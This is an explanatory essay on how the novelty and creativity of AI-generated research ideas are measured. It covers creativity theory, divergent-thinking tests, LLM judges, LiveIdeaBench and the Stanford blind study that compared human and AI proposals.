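# Measuring whether AI systems can generate genuinely novel research ideas

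## What makes a research idea novel?

A research idea is a proposal that states a research problem and a way to attack it, before any results exist. People used to write all such proposals, but now ideation systems write them too. An ideation system consists of a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to write text from very large amounts of existing text, together with any search, filtering and ranking its builders have added. Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 machine-written ideas for a single study, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. Judging which ideas are novel is much harder than generating them. Novelty is how far an idea differs from what people already knew or had already proposed, so it always depends on which earlier work the idea is compared with.

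*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), a Stanford study in which experts rated human and AI proposals, includes the full text of several proposals. One, written by an LLM, is called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" (SRUQ). It addresses the problem that language models often give wrong answers with great confidence. The model answers the same question several times, following different prompts, and then rates how well each pair of answers agrees. The answers form a network, with strong links between those that support each other. SRUQ calculates a "resonance score" from the shape of the network and converts it into an estimate of uncertainty. In the proposal's worked example, three lines of reasoning all conclude that a train at 60 miles an hour covers 150 miles in 2.5 hours, and the resonance score is 0.95 and the uncertainty 0.05.

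Three reviewers each gave the SRUQ proposal 6 out of 10 for novelty, a score meaning that an idea differs notably from existing ones, probably by enough for a new paper. One of them had searched for earlier work with exactly this idea and found none. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) then asked experts to check the same proposal for copying. It received the worst possible mark, for a one-to-one match with the method in *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023), and Lin and colleagues confirmed the match. Both methods sample several answers, score the similarity of each pair, treat the answers as points in a weighted network and compute uncertainty from the network.

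SRUQ has the language model itself compare the answers, whereas Lin and colleagues used word overlap or a smaller classifier, and the two methods compute different quantities from the network. These small differences appear in a list of components but not in a two-sentence description of each method. The shorter description seems fairer here, because the substitutions leave the design unchanged. But whether an idea is judged novel always depends on how detailed the comparison is.

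### New to whom?

A match with an earlier paper does not prove copying, since people often come up with the same idea independently. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if as far as anyone knows nobody had it before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark is no less imaginative because Shakespeare had the idea first.

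SRUQ is not historically new, but whether it was new to the system is a separate question. Boden can stipulate that the girl never read the play, but we can't assume the same of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind SRUQ, and the earlier method. The paper by Lin and colleagues appeared in 2023, and Gupta and Pruthi put the end of the model's training data at April 2024. The model may have learned the method in training or reassembled it from related work, and we can't tell which from the proposal's text alone. Judging what a system is capable of requires an answer to the psychological question, but only the historical one matters to someone deciding whether to spend a year on the idea.

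Novelty can also be judged relative to a field, a standard between new to one person and new in all of history. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) uses an LLM to score the novelty of methods and instructs it not to penalize a method for being common in other areas, such as climate science or finance, if nobody has applied it to the task in question. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, use a five-point scale on which applying a known approach in a new context typically earns a 3, "somewhat novel". The same transfer of a method could therefore score near the top of one scale and in the middle of the other, even with no disagreement about the facts.

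### New in what respect?

An idea can pose a new problem, offer a new method, or lead to a new finding. Si and colleagues assigned the topic of prompting methods that better quantify uncertainty, which left little room for a new problem in SRUQ. The problem it addressed was not new, so all its novelty had to come from the method.

Raters of another AI proposal from the same study did not separate the novelty of the problem from the novelty of the method. The proposal, "Temporal Dependency Unfolding", is a way of prompting a model to write code for systems whose state changes over time. Its three novelty scores were 6, 5 and 10, an average of 7. The reviewer who gave the 10 wrote that the idea "studies a very novel problem", while the reviewer who gave the 5 thought the method was close to existing work on code generation with intermediate reasoning. Both may have been right, but the average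 doesn't reflect either opinion.

Reviewers of finished papers also mix the novelty of a problem with the novelty of a method. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) collects remarks on novelty from reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. One reviewer praises a "completely new, critical, and timely research problem", while another says a paper's contribution is a new combination of existing techniques rather than a new method. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) scores problem and method separately, which avoids this confusion. On its five-point scale for problems, a cosmetic reframing of a known problem gets a 2 and a formulation that defines a whole new research area gets a 5. No such scale can measure the novelty of findings, because an idea has no findings until somebody does the research.

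### Combining, exploring, transforming

Boden also sorts creative ideas by how they come about. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists likened the atom to the solar system. Exploration and transformation both start from what she calls a conceptual space, an established style of thinking with its own rules, such as a theory in chemistry or a school of painting. Exploration finds new ideas within those rules, which Boden compares to a driver leaving the motorway for a side road that was always on the map but that the driver had never noticed. Transformation changes the rules. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, gives the example of benzene. Chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring, until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed one and opened up aromatic chemistry. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in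 Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives relativity and non-Euclidean geometry as examples of transformation, and its machine example of exploration is the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in a game of Go, which was startling but within the rules.

The line between exploration and transformation is not sharp. Some theorists hold that transformation is only exploration one level up, among possible sets of rules. Boden replies that only transformation changes the rules of the space. But she concedes that even a trivial rule change permits things that were impossible before, so someone still has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental, which is one reason nobody has a measure of transformation. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) sorts idea-generation methods into Boden's three categories, but the labels describe what a method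 tends towards, and a system built to challenge assumptions may still produce recombinations.

The kind of novelty AI can supply affects how it would speed up research. A system that only tunes known methods would adjust settings, swap one dataset for another, or add a term to a formula. Thousands of copies would work through the possibilities of existing methods sooner than people would, but the gains would shrink as the good possibilities ran out. A system that invents methods would open new spaces of possibilities, where tuning could start again. The size of the difference depends on how many good possibilities remain in the existing spaces. Boden notes that players have already made every possible move in noughts and crosses, while the number of moves in chess is astronomical. If a field resembles chess, tuning alone could advance it a great deal. She also observes that professional scientists,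 including Crick and Watson, mostly explore existing spaces, so the complaint that an AI system only explores is weaker than it sounds.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study of AI systems that devise training methods, rates the novelty of each method from 1 to 100. A known method with a new dataset or different settings scores between 21 and 40. A method with a substantial component or combination that no single earlier method contains scores between 41 and 60. The study scores surprise separately, based on whether a researcher who knew the literature would predictably have come up with the method. Separate scores are sensible, since an obvious idea can be new merely because nobody had written it down.

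### Value and feasibility

Creativity is usually defined as a combination of novelty and value, which Kim and Runco call originality and effectiveness in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. (Boden's shorter text adds surprise as a third part.) A creative idea needs both novelty and value, since a random number offered as the answer to a sum is original but worthless. If an idea scores 10 for novelty and 0 for value, an ordinary average still gives it a 5. Kim and Runco propose a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, so an idea with no value gets 0.

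The value of a research idea is how much it would contribute if it worked. Si and colleagues split this into expected effectiveness (the chance that a method beats existing ones) and excitement (the effect on the field). Feasibility is whether someone could carry out the proposed steps with the resources available. Their study assumed a typical doctoral student with one or two months, ample paid access to language models and few processors of their own. One reviewer marked a proposal down because it required retraining a model with 176 billion parameters. In a richer laboratory, or a few years later, the same proposal would deserve a higher feasibility score, but it would be no more novel.

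This is the main reason to score feasibility separately, but there is also a statistical one. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from 1 (they rise and fall in step) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (one rises as the other falls). In the Stanford reviews, the correlation between novelty and feasibility was −0.07, so neither score helps predict the other. Feasibility also had almost no correlation with the reviewers' overall scores, at 0.10, so readers can't infer it from an overall score. Novelty and excitement, by contrast, correlated at 0.72. New ideas may be more exciting, or reviewers who like an idea may raise both scores even though the form asks about them separately.

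### The tools of measurement

A blind rating is a score from an expert who does not know who or what wrote the text. Removing the name is not enough, because writing style also reveals the author. Si and colleagues put every proposal into one template and had an LLM rewrite it in a uniform style. In a small test afterwards, experts trying to tell AI proposals from human ones were right half the time, no better than chance.

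An LLM judge is a language model used in place of a human reviewer. It can score one idea at a time (pointwise judging) or choose the better of two (pairwise judging), and the method affects its accuracy. The models that Si and colleagues tested in 2024 predicted conference paper scores poorly, but the best of them picked the accepted paper from a pair 71% of the time.

Percentages like that one mean little unless we know how often guessing would be right. With pairs, guessing is right 50% of the time. But if 90 out of 100 ideas are not novel, a judge who always answers "not novel" is right 90% of the time without reading any of them. The kappa statistic corrects for this.

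κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A judge that agrees with experts no more often than chance gets a kappa of 0, and a perfect one gets 1. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on an automatic novelty checker that matched expert labels on 81% of 32 ideas, with a kappa of 0.59. These figures imply that about 54% would have matched by chance. With only 32 ideas, the true rate of agreement could easily be ten points higher or lower than 81%.

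To compare thousands of ideas, researchers use embeddings. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the texts are. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a cosine near 0 means the texts have little in common. Si and colleagues counted two ideas as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.8, but their own examples show that this threshold is blunt. "Quantum Superposition Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" both have a model consider several answers at once and estimate its uncertainty from how much they vary, yet the pair scored 0.77 and so counted as two different ideas. A pair with much less in common scored almost as high, at 0.70.

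Contamination is the presence of the answer, or of the idea itself, in a model's training data or search results. It can make a system that proposes ideas look better than it is. Tang and Yang let their systems retrieve only papers that existed at the chosen date, but a model may have been trained on later ones. Contamination can also mislead a judge. *InnoEval* (2026) warns its LLM judge that a search may return the very idea under review, and tells it to assume that a paper that looks identical is that idea and to deduct nothing for it. This rule makes sense when the ideas come from published papers, but under it SRUQ would have lost nothing for its match with Lin and colleagues.

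### Kinds of evidence

No single method observes novelty, value and feasibility together. Researchers draw on seven main kinds of evidence:

- Creativity tests set people or models a small standard task, such as naming words with unrelated meanings. They can observe a facility for unusual associations, outside any research.
- Blind expert ratings capture how new and promising an idea looks to informed readers, within the limits of what those readers have read and remember.
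- A search of the literature can find an earlier match. It can never establish that there is none.
- LLM judges compare an idea with the papers they retrieve or learned from in training, at a scale no panel of experts could manage.
- Carrying an idea out reveals whether it works and what it costs, though not whether it was new.
- In a time-split evaluation, a system sees only the literature before a certain date, and researchers compare its ideas with later publications. This can observe whether the system anticipated what people went on to do. A good idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss.
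- Checked discoveries, such as a verified proof or a successful laboratory test, can establish that a result is correct. Whether it was new, and how much of the idea came from the machine, takes further evidence.

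## How has creativity been measured in people and machines?

Psychologists tested people's creativity for decades before anyone gave the same tests to language models. The psychologist J. P. Guilford distinguished convergent thinking, which finds the one correct answer to a problem, from divergent thinking, which produces many answers to an open question. He thought intelligence tests neglected divergent thinking, and designed new tests for it.

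### Tests of divergent thinking

In Guilford's Alternate Uses task, a person has a few minutes to list uses for a common object such as a brick. Suppose someone writes that a brick could build a wall, build a chimney, hold a door open, weigh down papers, or be ground up to make red paint for a stage set. Scorers usually look at four things. Fluency is the number of uses, here five. Flexibility is the number of categories they fall into, here three (building, weights and pigment). Originality is how rare each answer is among everyone who took the test, so the paint would score well and the wall would not. Elaboration is the amount of detail, and only the paint answer has much.

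These scores are not fully objective. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) point out in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* that using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone had become one of the most common answers, though it was rare a decade earlier. The same answer can therefore earn different originality scores in different years. People who give more answers are also more likely to give a rare one, so fluency inflates originality scores. Scoring schemes also vary, and a typical one in *What Enables Novel Thoughts?* includes usefulness, which is not one of Guilford's four measures.

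Olson and colleagues wanted a test that a computer could score. Their Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program takes the first seven valid words, turns each into an embedding and averages the distance over all 21 pairs:

DAT = (100 / 21) × Σ (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)), summed over the 21 pairs of words

A pair of words with a cosine similarity of 0.2 counts as a distance of 80 in the average. Seven identical words would score 0, and the theoretical maximum is 200, but most people score between 65 and 90, with an average of about 78. The list "arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg, body" scores 50, while "hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin" scores 95. The task takes about a minute and a half. DAT scores are fairly consistent, correlating at 0.73 with the same people's scores two weeks later. They also correlated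 moderately, at between 0.32 and 0.51, with flexibility and originality on the full Alternate Uses task, an older test.

But a list of unrelated nouns doesn't solve any problem. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) objects that a creative idea must suit its context as well as being new. Its version of the test supplies a cue word, and the answers must relate to the cue while differing from each other. For the cue "rock", the words "guitar", "geology" and "cradle" would score well.

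A machine can also score well on the DAT without being creative. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) wrote a simple program that picks words by their embedding distances. It scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for LLMs. GPT-5.4, the best of the LLMs, put the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. The words within each list were varied, but the model seems to have had a stock answer. A person usually takes the test only once, so a stock answer would go unnoticed.

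### Agreement among experts

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out the consensual assessment technique, which rates products instead of testing people. It treats a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. Participants all make the same kind of thing, such as a paper collage or a short poem. Judges who know the field then rate every product, working alone and in a random order. The experimenter does not give them a definition of creativity. The judges compare the products with each other, not with the masterpieces of the field. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the experimenter can check whether the creativity ratings only reflect neat work. The ratings can serve as a measure of creativity only if the judges agree, so the experimenter also calculates how well they do.

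A common statistic for this last step is the intraclass correlation. It is near 1 when scores differ mainly because the products differ, and near 0 when they differ mainly because of the judges or chance. *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports it for six experts who rated 22 short machine-written ideas about partial differential equations. The correlation was 0.82 for originality, 0.78 for clarity and 0.45 for feasibility.

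Those figures are for the average of all six experts' ratings. For a single expert's ratings, they imply only about 0.44, 0.37 and 0.12. Two of the 22 ideas were almost word for word the same, yet one expert gave the first a 3 for originality and the second a 7. Averaging over a panel removes some of this noise.

However, judges can agree and still be wrong. SRUQ's three reviewers agreed exactly on its novelty, but all of them missed the earlier match.

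### Criteria for creative programs

Programs built to write poems or jokes might produce something that isn't a poem or a joke at all, a problem that psychologists could mostly ignore. The computer scientist Graeme Ritchie therefore starts with typicality, which is how clearly an item belongs to the intended kind, and then considers quality, which is how good an example it is. In *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007), human judges score both. They do not score novelty directly, because they would compare each item with everything they had read, and Ritchie wants to know what was new to the program.

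For Ritchie, an item can be novel because it is untypical of its kind or because it is absent from the inspiring set, the examples that guided the program's construction. Ritchie considers only the outputs, not how the program made them, because we usually judge human artists that way too.

Ritchie turns these quantities into 18 criteria, most of which require a ratio to exceed a threshold. Suppose an ideation system produces ten ideas, three of them copied from its inspiring set.

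| Idea | Typicality | Quality | Copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | yes |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes |
| D | 0.9 | 0.4 | no |
| E | 0.8 | 0.7 | no |
| F | 0.6 | 0.7 | no |
| G | 0.6 | 0.6 | no |
| H | 0.5 | 0.6 | no |
| I | 0.4 | 0.8 | no |
| J | 0.2 | 0.3 | no |

In this example, an idea is good if its quality is at least 0.7 and untypical if its typicality is at most 0.5, and the pass mark for each ratio is 0.5. One of Ritchie's ratios is the share of all outputs that are good. The system passes with 6/10, or 0.6, although half of the good ideas are copies. Another ratio is the share of new outputs that are both good and untypical. Only idea I qualifies, so the system fails with 1/7, or 0.14, which suggests that it is competent but derivative.

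If a quality of 0.6 now counts as good and a typicality of 0.6 counts as untypical, the first ratio for the same ten ideas rises to 8/10 and the second to 4/7, or 0.57, so the system passes both tests. If good ideas must instead have a quality of at least 0.8, with the original limit on typicality, the ratios are 4/10 and 1/7 and the system fails both. Ritchie doesn't fix the thresholds, so anyone using the criteria should choose them before seeing the scores, or show how the verdict varies with them.

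Low typicality is a poor sign of novelty in research ideas, because a proposal can follow a standard format and still contain a new method. An LLM's closest equivalent to an inspiring set is its training data, which is too large to read and often secret, so nobody can fill in the last column of the table or calculate the second ratio.

### Search, process and definitions

Geraint Wiggins recast Boden's account of creativity in terms of search. His framework consists of a universe of all possible items, a set of rules that defines the accepted conceptual space, a strategy for moving through the universe and a way of evaluating the items found. The poetry program McGonagall fits this framework well. A grammar determines which texts are acceptable, the search repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates, and the program scores each candidate for rhythm and closeness to an intended message.

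Wiggins's framework helps diagnose failures, though it does not produce a creativity score. If the accepted space contains nothing of value, the rules have to change. If it contains valuable items that the program never reaches, the search strategy is at fault. A search sometimes finds something valuable outside the accepted space, which is a reason to widen the rules. Boden calls this kind of change transformation. For an ideation system, the practical question is whether poor results come from where it looks or how it chooses among the ideas it finds.

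Simon Colton, who developed a program called The Painting Fool, thought that judging only outputs left out too much, because people's opinion of a painting depends partly on how they think it was made. He argued that people will not regard a program as creative unless it appears to have skill, appreciation and imagination. An ideation system that writes a coherent proposal shows skill, and one that reliably picks out its better proposals shows something like appreciation. Imagination is harder to establish, because we would have to know that the idea did not come from the training data or the prompt. Colton's requirement also concerns how people perceive a program, which a fluent explanation might improve without improving the ideas.

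Anna Jordanous proposed a procedure that can accommodate any of these views. It is called SPECS, short for Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems, and has three steps:

1. State what creativity means, both in general and in the field in question.
2. Turn that definition into explicit standards.
3. Test the system against the standards and report the results.

To help with the first step, Jordanous and Bill Keller collected 694 words characteristic of academic writing on creativity and grouped them into 14 components, including independence, social interaction and dealing with uncertainty. The components can have different weights in different fields. Interaction with others matters a lot in jazz improvisation but may matter little in a mathematical proof. SPECS can't be used to determine which definition is correct, but it makes disagreements easier to trace. If one evaluator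 gives full credit for bringing a known method into a new field and another does not, the difference will be visible in their written standards.

How to evaluate creative programs remained unsettled. Lamb (2018) surveyed the field, questioned the reliability and validity of many proposed measures, and found that many had little grounding in the psychology or philosophy of human creativity.

### LiveIdeaBench

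Ruan and colleagues applied Guilford's categories to science in a benchmark called LiveIdeaBench. A model receives a single keyword, such as "meiosis" or "genetic drift", and has to propose a scientific idea in no more than 100 words. The 1,180 keywords cover 22 fields. The judges are ten LLMs with high scores on a general benchmark, LiveBench, and no more than two come from the same organisation. Three judges, chosen at random, score each idea from 1 to 10 for originality, feasibility and clarity, and no model judges its own ideas. Some of the lowest-scoring responses contain only a model's remarks about the task and no idea, which supports Ritchie's decision to ask about typicality first.

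The other two scores, fluency and flexibility, take their names from Guilford but measure different things. For fluency, a judge compares ideas that a model produced for the same keyword, and gives 10 if they are completely different and 1 if they are essentially the same. This measures variety, whereas Guilford counted answers. Flexibility measures how consistently a model performs across keywords. The benchmark averages the model's other four scores for each keyword and takes the 30th percentile, a level that the model exceeds on about 70% of keywords. The overall score is the average of all five. Because flexibility is calculated partly from fluency, a model that repeats itself loses points for both.

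The published results cover 41 models from a March 2025 ranking, which are well behind today's best. The "thinking" version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 7.22, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 7.18, and Amazon's Nova Lite came last with 6.05. The correlation between overall scores and general ability, as measured by LiveBench, was only 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.62). Ruan and colleagues conclude that general intelligence is a poor predictor of scientific idea generation. Their main examples include QwQ-32B-preview, which came eighth on LiveIdeaBench but fourth from last on general ability, and o3-mini-high, which has high general ability but came 35th for ideas.

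The models rank differently on originality alone, where o3-mini-high came 9th, with 7.52, and QwQ-32B-preview came 32nd, with 6.87. The variety of QwQ's ideas contributed much to its high overall rank, earning it 7.49 for fluency against 5.27 for o3-mini-high. These two models are therefore weak evidence that originality is separate from general ability.

The originality scores are also limited because the judges see only the text of an idea and do not search the literature, so a well-written copy of an unfamiliar method could score highly. Human experts also rated the 22 ideas about differential equations. Calculated from the published ratings, the correlation between the LLM panel's average originality scores and the experts' is about 0.8. The LLMs gave higher scores, with a mean of 7.2 against the experts' 5.1. Both groups ranked the same five ideas lowest, all of which propose little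 more than using machine learning to solve difficult equations. Without these five, the correlation drops to about 0.5. Removing the extremes usually weakens a correlation, but the drop suggests that LLM judges are better at spotting vague ideas than at ranking the rest.

### Do high scores predict good research ideas?

Studies disagree about how strongly people's Alternate Uses scores correlate with their creative achievements. *The Role of Semantic Associations as a Metacognitive Cue* cites several studies that found moderate to large correlations with real achievements in the arts and sciences. Schapiro and colleagues cite two meta-analyses (pooled results from many studies) that found correlations of only 0.17 and 0.22 with people's own reports of their creative achievements. At that level, the scores account for 3 to 5% of the variation in reported achievement. A test with correlations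 this low might help in comparing large groups, but would be of little use for choosing whom to hire as a researcher.

Schapiro and colleagues gave four word tests to 55 LLMs and compared the scores with the models' results on creative benchmarks. Two of the tests were the DAT and its version with a cue word. In the third, PACE, a model writes chains of associations, and the score depends on how far each word is from the earlier ones. The fourth, the Remote Associates Test, measures convergent thinking by having the model find the one word that links three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "swiss" and "cake".

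More capable models do better on most tests, so a creativity test might only be measuring general ability. To check this, Schapiro and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to predict each benchmark score, and then correlated the word tests with the part of the score that MMLU-Pro didn't predict. The table gives correlations before and after this adjustment for the creative writing benchmark EQ-Bench and for LiveIdeaBench.

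| Test | Writing, before | Writing, after | LiveIdeaBench, before | LiveIdeaBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAT | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| DAT with cue word | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| PACE | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Remote Associates | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The DAT predicts creative writing, and the link remained statistically significant after the adjustment on all three writing benchmarks in the study. For scientific ideas, only PACE had a significant correlation, and it was no longer significant after the adjustment.

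A small adjusted correlation is not always the fault of the test. If a benchmark mostly reflects general ability, there is little left over to predict. Let v be the correlation between test and benchmark, and R the correlation between benchmark and general ability. Schapiro and colleagues prove that the size of the adjusted correlation can't exceed

v√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − v²)

For a test that predicts the benchmark perfectly, v is 1 and the limit is √(1 − R²). On a writing benchmark based on users' votes, R is 0.87, so even a perfect test could reach only 0.49. On LiveIdeaBench, R is 0.18 and the limit is 0.98, so a good test could have shown a strong link with scientific ideas.

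The adjusted comparisons for LiveIdeaBench included only 20 to 22 models, so the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.56 or more, and a weaker link may exist. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that word tests predict how LLM judges rate 100-word proposals. A more direct test would have people carry out ideas from models with high and low DAT scores and compare the results.

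## Do experts rate AI ideas as more novel than human ideas?

Word tests and LLM judges can only approximate what researchers would think of an idea, so Si and colleagues had researchers rate ideas directly. Their 2024 Stanford study was the first large blind comparison of human and AI proposals, and the experts rated the AI proposals as more novel. Those proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now more than two years old, so the result doesn't show what current systems can do.

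### The Stanford study

Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in natural-language processing to write one idea each. Most were doctoral students, and on average they had published 12 papers. They had ten days to write and spent an average of 5.5 hours on the task. Each received $300, and the writers of the five highest-scoring ideas got a $1,000 bonus. Then 79 reviewers, 24 of whom had also written ideas, rated the proposals. Nobody reviewed their own idea or one from their own institution.

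All the ideas concerned prompting, which means getting better results from a language model by changing what it is asked and how. They covered seven topics: bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factual accuracy, mathematics and uncertainty. Each writer chose a topic, and the AI system produced an idea on the same one, because a model choosing freely might have picked duller topics than people did, which would have skewed the scores. The writers and the system received the same instructions, worked example and template, which had fields for the problem, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan. An LLM then made the style uniform, and Si checked that the human proposals had kept their content.

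The AI system worked in three stages. It first searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, collected up to 120 papers on the topic, and scored them for relevance and interest. It then generated 4,000 short "seed" ideas per topic. Each request to the model included ten papers chosen at random from the best-scoring ones, six example ideas, and the titles of its earlier ideas to discourage repetition. Most of the ideas were still near-duplicates, and after a program removed these, about 200 distinct ideas per topic remained.

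In the last stage, Claude judged pairs of proposals in a Swiss-system tournament. Each round pairs proposals with similar scores, and the winner of each pair gains a point. After five rounds, about six of 200 proposals are undefeated, close to the seven that each topic needed on average. Si and colleagues had tested the method on 1,200 conference submissions about language models. The conference's reviewers had given an average score of 6.42 to the ten submissions the method ranked highest and 4.69 to the ten it ranked lowest.

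The panel rated three sets of 49 ideas each: the human ideas, the system's top-ranked ideas, and a set that Si picked by hand from the system's output. Seventeen ideas were in both AI sets. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
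| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

A novelty score of 6 means that an idea is probably new enough for a paper. The average AI idea scored just under 6, and the average human idea scored more than a point below it.

Si and colleagues tested in three ways whether the gap in novelty could be due to chance, because the answer depends on what counts as one observation. The first test treated every review as a separate observation and found less than a 1% probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap. But two reviews of the same idea are not independent, so this test overstates the amount of evidence. The second test averaged the reviews of each idea and compared groups of 49 ideas. The averages hardly changed, at 4.86 for human ideas, 5.62 for AI ideas and 5.78 for the hand-picked AI ideas. The probability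 was 3% for the AI ideas and below 1% for the hand-picked set. The third test compared scores from the same reviewer, in case lenient reviewers had received more AI ideas. The 70 reviewers who had rated both human ideas and the system's own choices gave the AI ideas 0.94 points more for novelty on average. All three tests correct for the higher risk of a false positive when making several comparisons at once.

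The gap is moderate. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random AI idea would have a higher average novelty score than a random human idea about two-thirds of the time.

None of the tests found a significant difference in feasibility between the AI and human ideas, but there may still be one. The first test's figures are compatible with the AI ideas scoring anywhere from about 0.8 points lower than the human ideas to about 0.2 points higher. Si and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to settle the question. The ideas the system chose itself were more novel than the human ideas but not significantly better overall. Only the hand-picked AI ideas had a higher overall score than the human ideas, and only in two of the three tests.

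### Was the comparison fair?

The human ideas may not have been the writers' best. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 writers said they had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. Si and colleagues conclude that they probably collected median ideas. However, the survey asked the writers to compare their idea with ones they had worked on, which people select from a larger number. If the writers judged their own work fairly, an idea slightly above the middle of that group is better than a typical idea.

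Some writers may also have aimed for something other than novelty. Reviewers often described the human ideas as small changes to known techniques or as safe bets. One wrote, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work."

To address the objection about effort, Si and colleagues planned to compare AI ideas with papers accepted at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. These papers would be a much harder standard than ideas written in an afternoon. In July 2024, they generated AI ideas on 23 topics from the EMNLP call for papers and stored them before the conference announced its accepted papers. They intended to compare the quality of the ideas and the papers, and to check how much the two overlapped.

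The ideas were also selected differently. Each person submitted one idea, while the AI's 49 were chosen as the best from roughly 1,400 distinct candidates. Zhang and colleagues therefore read the result as a comparison of two particular processes for generating and selecting ideas. This selection is fair when asking whether such a system can supply proposals that look novel, since heavy sampling is part of how it works, but it matters when asking whether a typical AI idea is more novel than a typical human one. Having reviewers rate a random sample of the AI's ideas would have answered the second question, but the study didn't do this.

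There are some signs that selection did little to increase novelty. When Si and colleagues tested Claude's pairwise ranking on the finished proposals, it agreed with the reviewers 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Si's own selection replaced 32 of the 49 ideas but raised average novelty by only 0.17 points. But both AI sets had been through some selection, so we can't tell from either figure how an unselected idea would have scored.

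The AI proposals were also longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones. The template and the rewriting standardized headings and style but not length, and the three tests don't adjust for it. A longer proposal might seem more original because it has more parts that a reviewer could find new. But reviewers often complained that the AI ideas were vague about implementation, so the extra length didn't always improve their opinion. The lengths overlap a great deal (444 to 1,704 words for people and 706 to 1,745 for the AI), so a further analysis could compare only proposals of similar length.

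Reviewers agreed only weakly with each other. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* reports a correlation of 0.26 between the novelty scores from two halves of the panel. Averaging over 49 ideas removes much of this noise, but it doesn't correct for a blind spot that the reviewers share, as they did with SRUQ. If AI proposals more often restate obscure work in unfamiliar terms, their average novelty score will be too high, and none of the three tests could detect this.

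Si and colleagues accept that ratings of ideas alone are subjective, so they had researchers carry out a sample of the ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AI ideas then lost more points than the human ones on every measure rated at both stages. Si and colleagues chose prompting research because its projects are quick and need little computing, which made it practical to carry out the ideas. They grant that other fields might give different results.

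### Newer models and other sciences

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Stanford study that uses a newer model but keeps the same design, with experts rating the novelty of human and AI ideas blind. Later comparisons have changed at least one important part of that design, usually who wrote the human ideas or what the reviewers scored.

The closest thing to a second positive result is a small psychology study. *When ChatGPT Writes Your Research Proposal* (Eymann, Lachmann and Czernochowski, 2025) asked ten graduate students and ChatGPT-4 to propose an experiment based on a fictitious survey. In the survey, introverted students liked rock music and ordered pizza with peppers and mushrooms, while extroverts liked calmer music and ordered eggplant and corn. A fictitious colleague attributed the calmer taste in music to magnesium in the eggplant, and the experiment had to test whether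 personality was a better explanation. Two experienced psychologists, unaware that any of the proposals came from an AI, gave ChatGPT's five proposals a median of 129 points out of 130 and the students' proposals a median of 105. ChatGPT also scored higher for originality.

The students were working for course credit. The five AI proposals came from one model answering one prompt, so they are more like five drafts by one author than the work of five authors. Every AI experiment had exactly five steps and ended with a statistical analysis, whereas the students suggested food diaries, blood samples and comparing how long people stayed in two rooms with different music. One AI proposal included taking blood samples but never used them. The raters still found the AI's procedures logical, and Eymann and colleagues suspect that elaborate language and longer explanations helped. This somewhat supports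 the concern about length in the Stanford study.

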